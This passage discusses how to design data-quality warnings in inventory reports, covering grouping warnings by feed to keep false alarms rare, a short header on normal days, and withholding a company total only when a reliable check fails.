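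Grouping the warnings by feed keeps them rare. If each warning has a 1% chance of a false alarm per day, separate warnings for 30 figures would put at least one false warning in about 26% of reports, compared with 1% for a single warning. On a normal day, the header can be one line, such as "5 of 5 warehouses counted since 05:00", so the longer version stands out.

Leaving out the company total is probably more effective than any warning, because a manager can skip a warning above a total of 10,000 units and use the total anyway. If the total is missing, she has to find out why before she can place her order. Each false alarm then holds up somebody's work, so the company should withhold a figure only when a check with few false alarms has failed. For a less certain fault, such as a value that has repeated four times, it could print the figure with its date and put it at the top of that day's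 audit list.
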